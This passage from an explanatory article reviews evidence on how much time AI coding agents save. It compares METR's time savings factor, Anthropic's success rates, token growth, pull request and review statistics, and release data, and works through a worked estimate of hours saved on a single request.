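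Verified success may understate how often agents finish. A satisfied user can close the window without saying so, or test and commit the code later. Managers had the highest verified rate of any large occupation, and Anthropic suggests that they may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. Planning, analysis and writing also produce fewer tests and commits than coding. But that explains only a little of the low rate, because people in software occupations reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 30% of all their sessions.

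The strict measure can also overstate success, because an agent may pass tests it wrote itself and a commit may contain half-finished work. The loose measure counts a session the same whether the agent did a tenth of the job or nine-tenths. Neither measures *c*, the share of the work that nobody has to redo, although an estimate between the two rates seems reasonable.

Anthropic doesn't report success rates for eight-hour requests, which give an agent more chances to fail than shorter ones. People who ask for an entire app in one line may also do worse than average, since the expertise rating depends partly on how precisely they give directions. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into problems without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

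### METR's time savings factor

In February 2026, METR tried to measure time savings directly, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. One model shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Failed requests, abandoned ideas and time spent setting up agents counted as zero. The time savings factor therefore partly reflects whether work was completed, unlike the Codex figures.

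METR measured attention time by counting every 10-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. A one-line reply counts as ten minutes, and half an hour of reading without typing counts as zero. The developer in the billing example sent two requests about half an hour apart, so METR's method would count 20 minutes of attention rather than 15, and her factor would be 18 instead of 24.

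METR counts each window only once, even if the person wrote to several agents in it. Suppose a developer spends an hour switching between three agents, and each produces work that would take two hours by hand. Her factor is 6. If METR had counted the full hour for each session, the factor would have been 2, because her time would have added up to three hours.

The staff members' factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 once METR allowed for day-to-day variation. The central estimates were:

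| Staff member | Time savings factor | Average agents running | Factor per agent | Hours of Claude Code use per active day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.32 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.52 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.40 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.17 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.19 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.05 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The average number of agents covers only the time when at least one was active, and it leaves out helper agents. People had higher factors when they ran more agents, but METR says it can't establish that concurrency was the cause. Concurrency doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the factors differ 5.5-fold between A and G and still differ 2.5-fold when divided by the number of agents (fourth column).

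Staff member A also wrote detailed plans and checking instructions in advance, which sometimes let agents work for one to three hours or more without him. Those plans could have raised both his factor and the number of agents he could manage. He used a loop that repeatedly feeds an agent the same prompt, which can inflate concurrency while the agent does no real work.

METR calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made these people. GPT-5 tended to estimate longer times than people did. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks, every answer was below the calculated factor. The factor also covers only work done with Claude Code. If a researcher works four times as fast with Claude Code for four hours and spends another four in meetings, her output for the day is 2.5 times what it would have been.

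The bound is soft because the true time savings could exceed it. Someone might save even more time with AI outside Claude Code, for example in a chatbot, although METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

### Would anyone have done the work by hand?

METR treats the factor as an upper bound mainly because people use agents for work they would otherwise skip. It cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done without AI. METR also examined eight *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join a project. The staff member said 3.5 of the eight wouldn't have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

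Eight pull requests from one person are weak evidence for an exact share, but optional work can easily produce the largest estimated savings. The highest savings factor METR found for a single transcript was 196, for a session in which staff member A asked an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that the work would take a human 785 minutes, and the method counted about four minutes of his attention. Someone doing this by hand might have looked at three or four tools and picked one.

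In a later survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

The respondents weren't a representative sample, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. But general optimism would inflate the reported gains in both speed and value, so it doesn't easily explain why the reported gain in speed was much larger.

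Epoch AI's analysis of Codex's core contributors is stronger evidence of finished work, because it includes only accepted changes. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributor-days contained an estimated 24 or more hours of work, which nobody could do by hand in one day. Epoch AI's summary compares this with 2% a year earlier, but that figure represents only two of 101 contributor-days, so the rise since late 2025 is more reliable evidence of growth.

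Epoch AI doesn't measure how long the contributors spent directing their agents or whether they would have made the same changes by hand. It also assigns hours to the days on which people committed their work. If an engineer worked on a change for three days but committed it only on the last, all the hours would count toward that day.

### Why METR's experiment became hard to run

An experiment could avoid having to guess what people would have done by hand. Developers list the tasks they intend to do, then are randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. METR's first experiment of this kind, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer.

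METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

In February 2026, METR (2026) called these results an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept working without AI.

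An experiment can miss much of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 10% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%, but if she withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the experiment measures only 10%.

Concurrent agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, then had trouble saying how long the original task had taken. METR's 10-minute windows don't rely on people's memory, but they have no comparison group.

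METR considers the experimental result a likely lower bound and the transcript factor a soft upper bound. Taking 18% less time equals a factor of 1.2, while the transcript factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6. The two studies cover different people, tasks and months, so they can't establish a single true value between those figures.

### Why 13 times the tokens isn't 13 times the work

In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens per month as in November 2025, according to Johnston and colleagues. For the median researcher, the increase was more than 50-fold. Tokens are a poor measure of finished work because their number depends on how an employee uses AI as well as on how much they get done:

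output tokens = requests × model calls per request × tokens per call

OpenAI's legal staff switched from ChatGPT to Codex during this period. If a lawyer sent the same number of requests, but each now took 6.6 model calls (the Copilot average), each twice as long as a chat answer, her token use would rise 13-fold, though she might review no more contracts than before.

Some of the additional tokens probably produce more or better work. An agent can check every clause of a contract against a company's standard terms, while a chatbot might only summarize the contract. But retries, duplicate attempts and messages between agents also use tokens.

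*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares AI use with output at a mid-sized software company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request grew about 12-fold, though pull requests also became larger. The company was replacing Cursor, whose cost isn't in these figures, so total AI spending grew less sharply.

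### More pull requests, and more work for reviewers

In June 2025, the same company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues collected records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month before the goal was announced and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

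That figure includes the effect of anything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. By their main estimate, AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output jumped by about 12% at first and grew further as people used the tools more.

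Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, and productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so the 1.46 doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from other statistical methods range from about 14% to 42%, and those at the low end were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Because the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. In code projects that began before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

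He and colleagues found that developers did not split their work into smaller pieces, even though the company had made pull requests its target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Developers worked slightly more, with active days rising from 14.1 to 15.2 a month and off-hours activity from 7% to 11%, but the additional days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes employees at another technology company who also took on more tasks and worked longer hours after adopting AI.

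Pull requests at He and colleagues' company tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

METR's time savings factor leaves out the time colleagues spend on review, because it counts only the attention of the person who runs the agent. If she saves three hours and a colleague spends one hour reviewing the change, the company saves two. The colleague can approve the change without reading it, but then a mistake in it may cause problems for someone later.

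He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but the reversal rate wouldn't reveal working code that is hard to change later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that coding agents increased warnings from automatic code checks by about 18% and a measure of how hard code is to follow by about 39%. An estimate of hours saved made on the day of the task can't include the time people will later spend dealing with these problems.

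Lower review rates appear at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without visible AI use, and the rate for those with visible AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes, so it may reflect the kind of developer who uses agents. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

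### From code to released software

A pull request is still only a step toward software that people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocompletion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own. The closer a measure is to finished software, the smaller the increase:

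| Measure | After adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions of software that developers publish, rose by only 30%.

The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because a developer from the same year might also be using AI undetected, which would make the tools look less effective. People may also adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period, so the researchers required the match to have made a pull request on the corresponding date. They found very small effects when they applied the same method to two tools without AI.

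Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what belongs in a release, combine the changes and check that they work. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *G* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by:

(θ × *G*⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the paper's estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). The parameter θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the extra code. If θ is one half, 2.8 times as much code raises the next stage's output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to do the rest.

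The 30% figure comes mostly from public projects, so it misses software that companies build for internal use. It also leaves out developers who made no releases before they adopted the tool, including anyone who published their first program with an agent's help, because their percentage growth is undefined. Only 3,033 of about 41,000 Codex adopters remained in the release sample.

The researchers tracked people for about 30 weeks after adoption, which may be too short for a large project. A release can also contain one new feature or twenty, so 30% more releases could mean considerably more than 30% more software, or less if the releases are trivial.

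### What eight estimated hours might save

Suppose the developer from the billing example asks for a page where customers can dispute a charge, and the classifier estimates eight hours. The logs contain no other information about what happened. The next table lists assumptions about the average request of this kind and shows how many hours the request saves when one assumption changes and the others stay at their middle values.

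| Assumption | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic | Hours saved, pessimistic | Hours saved, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time by hand (*H*) | 4 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Share of the work replaced (*c*) | 30% | 60% | 90% | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| Share she would have done (*q*) | 53% | 73% | 100% | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Attention, including review (*A*) | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.1 | 2.1 |

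The values for *H* reflect typical errors in the estimates. The middle value is below eight because GPT-5 usually overestimated in METR's test. The range for *c* runs roughly from Anthropic's verified success rate to its partial success rate. The 73% comes from Anthropic's internal survey and the 53% from METR's eight pull requests. The attention times are guesses, and the middle case assumes one hour for the developer and half an hour for a reviewer. OpenAI's researchers had to step in on more than half of their successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours, so half an hour in total is optimistic.

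With all the middle values, the request saves about 1.1 hours:

6 × 0.6 × 0.73 − 1.5 ≈ 1.1

A defensible estimate of the time saved is between zero and about three hours. The estimate could range from a loss of nearly two hours if every assumption is set to its pessimistic value to a saving of 8.5 hours if all are set to their optimistic values, but the assumptions are unlikely to all err in the same direction.

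A little more information would change the answer considerably. If the developer's manager had assigned her the page and the company used it as delivered, *c* and *q* would both be 1, and the middle estimate would rise to 4.5 hours. If she was only curious whether the agent could build such a page, the request saved no time.

METR's method would give the average request in the middle case a factor of 4.8, since 60% of eight hours is 4.8 hours and the developer spent one hour. But for each hour she and the reviewer spent, the agent replaced only about 1.75 hours of work that she would otherwise have done.

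### The value of work nobody would have done

Counting only hours saved wrongly assigns no value to new work. Customers can benefit from the dispute page even if the developer would never have built it by hand. A test suite that nobody had time to write, or an analysis that would have taken a week, can also be valuable.

The estimated hours are usually an upper limit on the value of this kind of work. If she was willing to spend at most three hours on the page, she wouldn't have built it by hand, which takes six. With an agent it takes 1.5 hours of her attention, so the page is worth building and she gains the equivalent of the other 1.5 hours. Counting the classifier's eight hours as saved would overstate that gain more than fivefold, but it would also be wrong to count no gain at all.

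The ceiling doesn't apply to someone who lacks the skills. A script that takes an experienced programmer eight hours might take an accountant three months, including time to learn programming, and it could be worth several weeks of her time. Agents seem to make such work possible. In Anthropic's data, people outside software occupations reached verified success in 26% of sessions, close to the 30% for people in software. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised managers' pull requests by about 86%, more than for any group of engineers, probably because many managers had written little code before.

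People may produce more work without others valuing it. Demirer and colleagues studied new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. Some of those apps may be poor, and others may need more time for people to discover them. Marketplace data also excludes programs that people build only for themselves, such as the accountant's script, which can be useful even if nobody else uses them.
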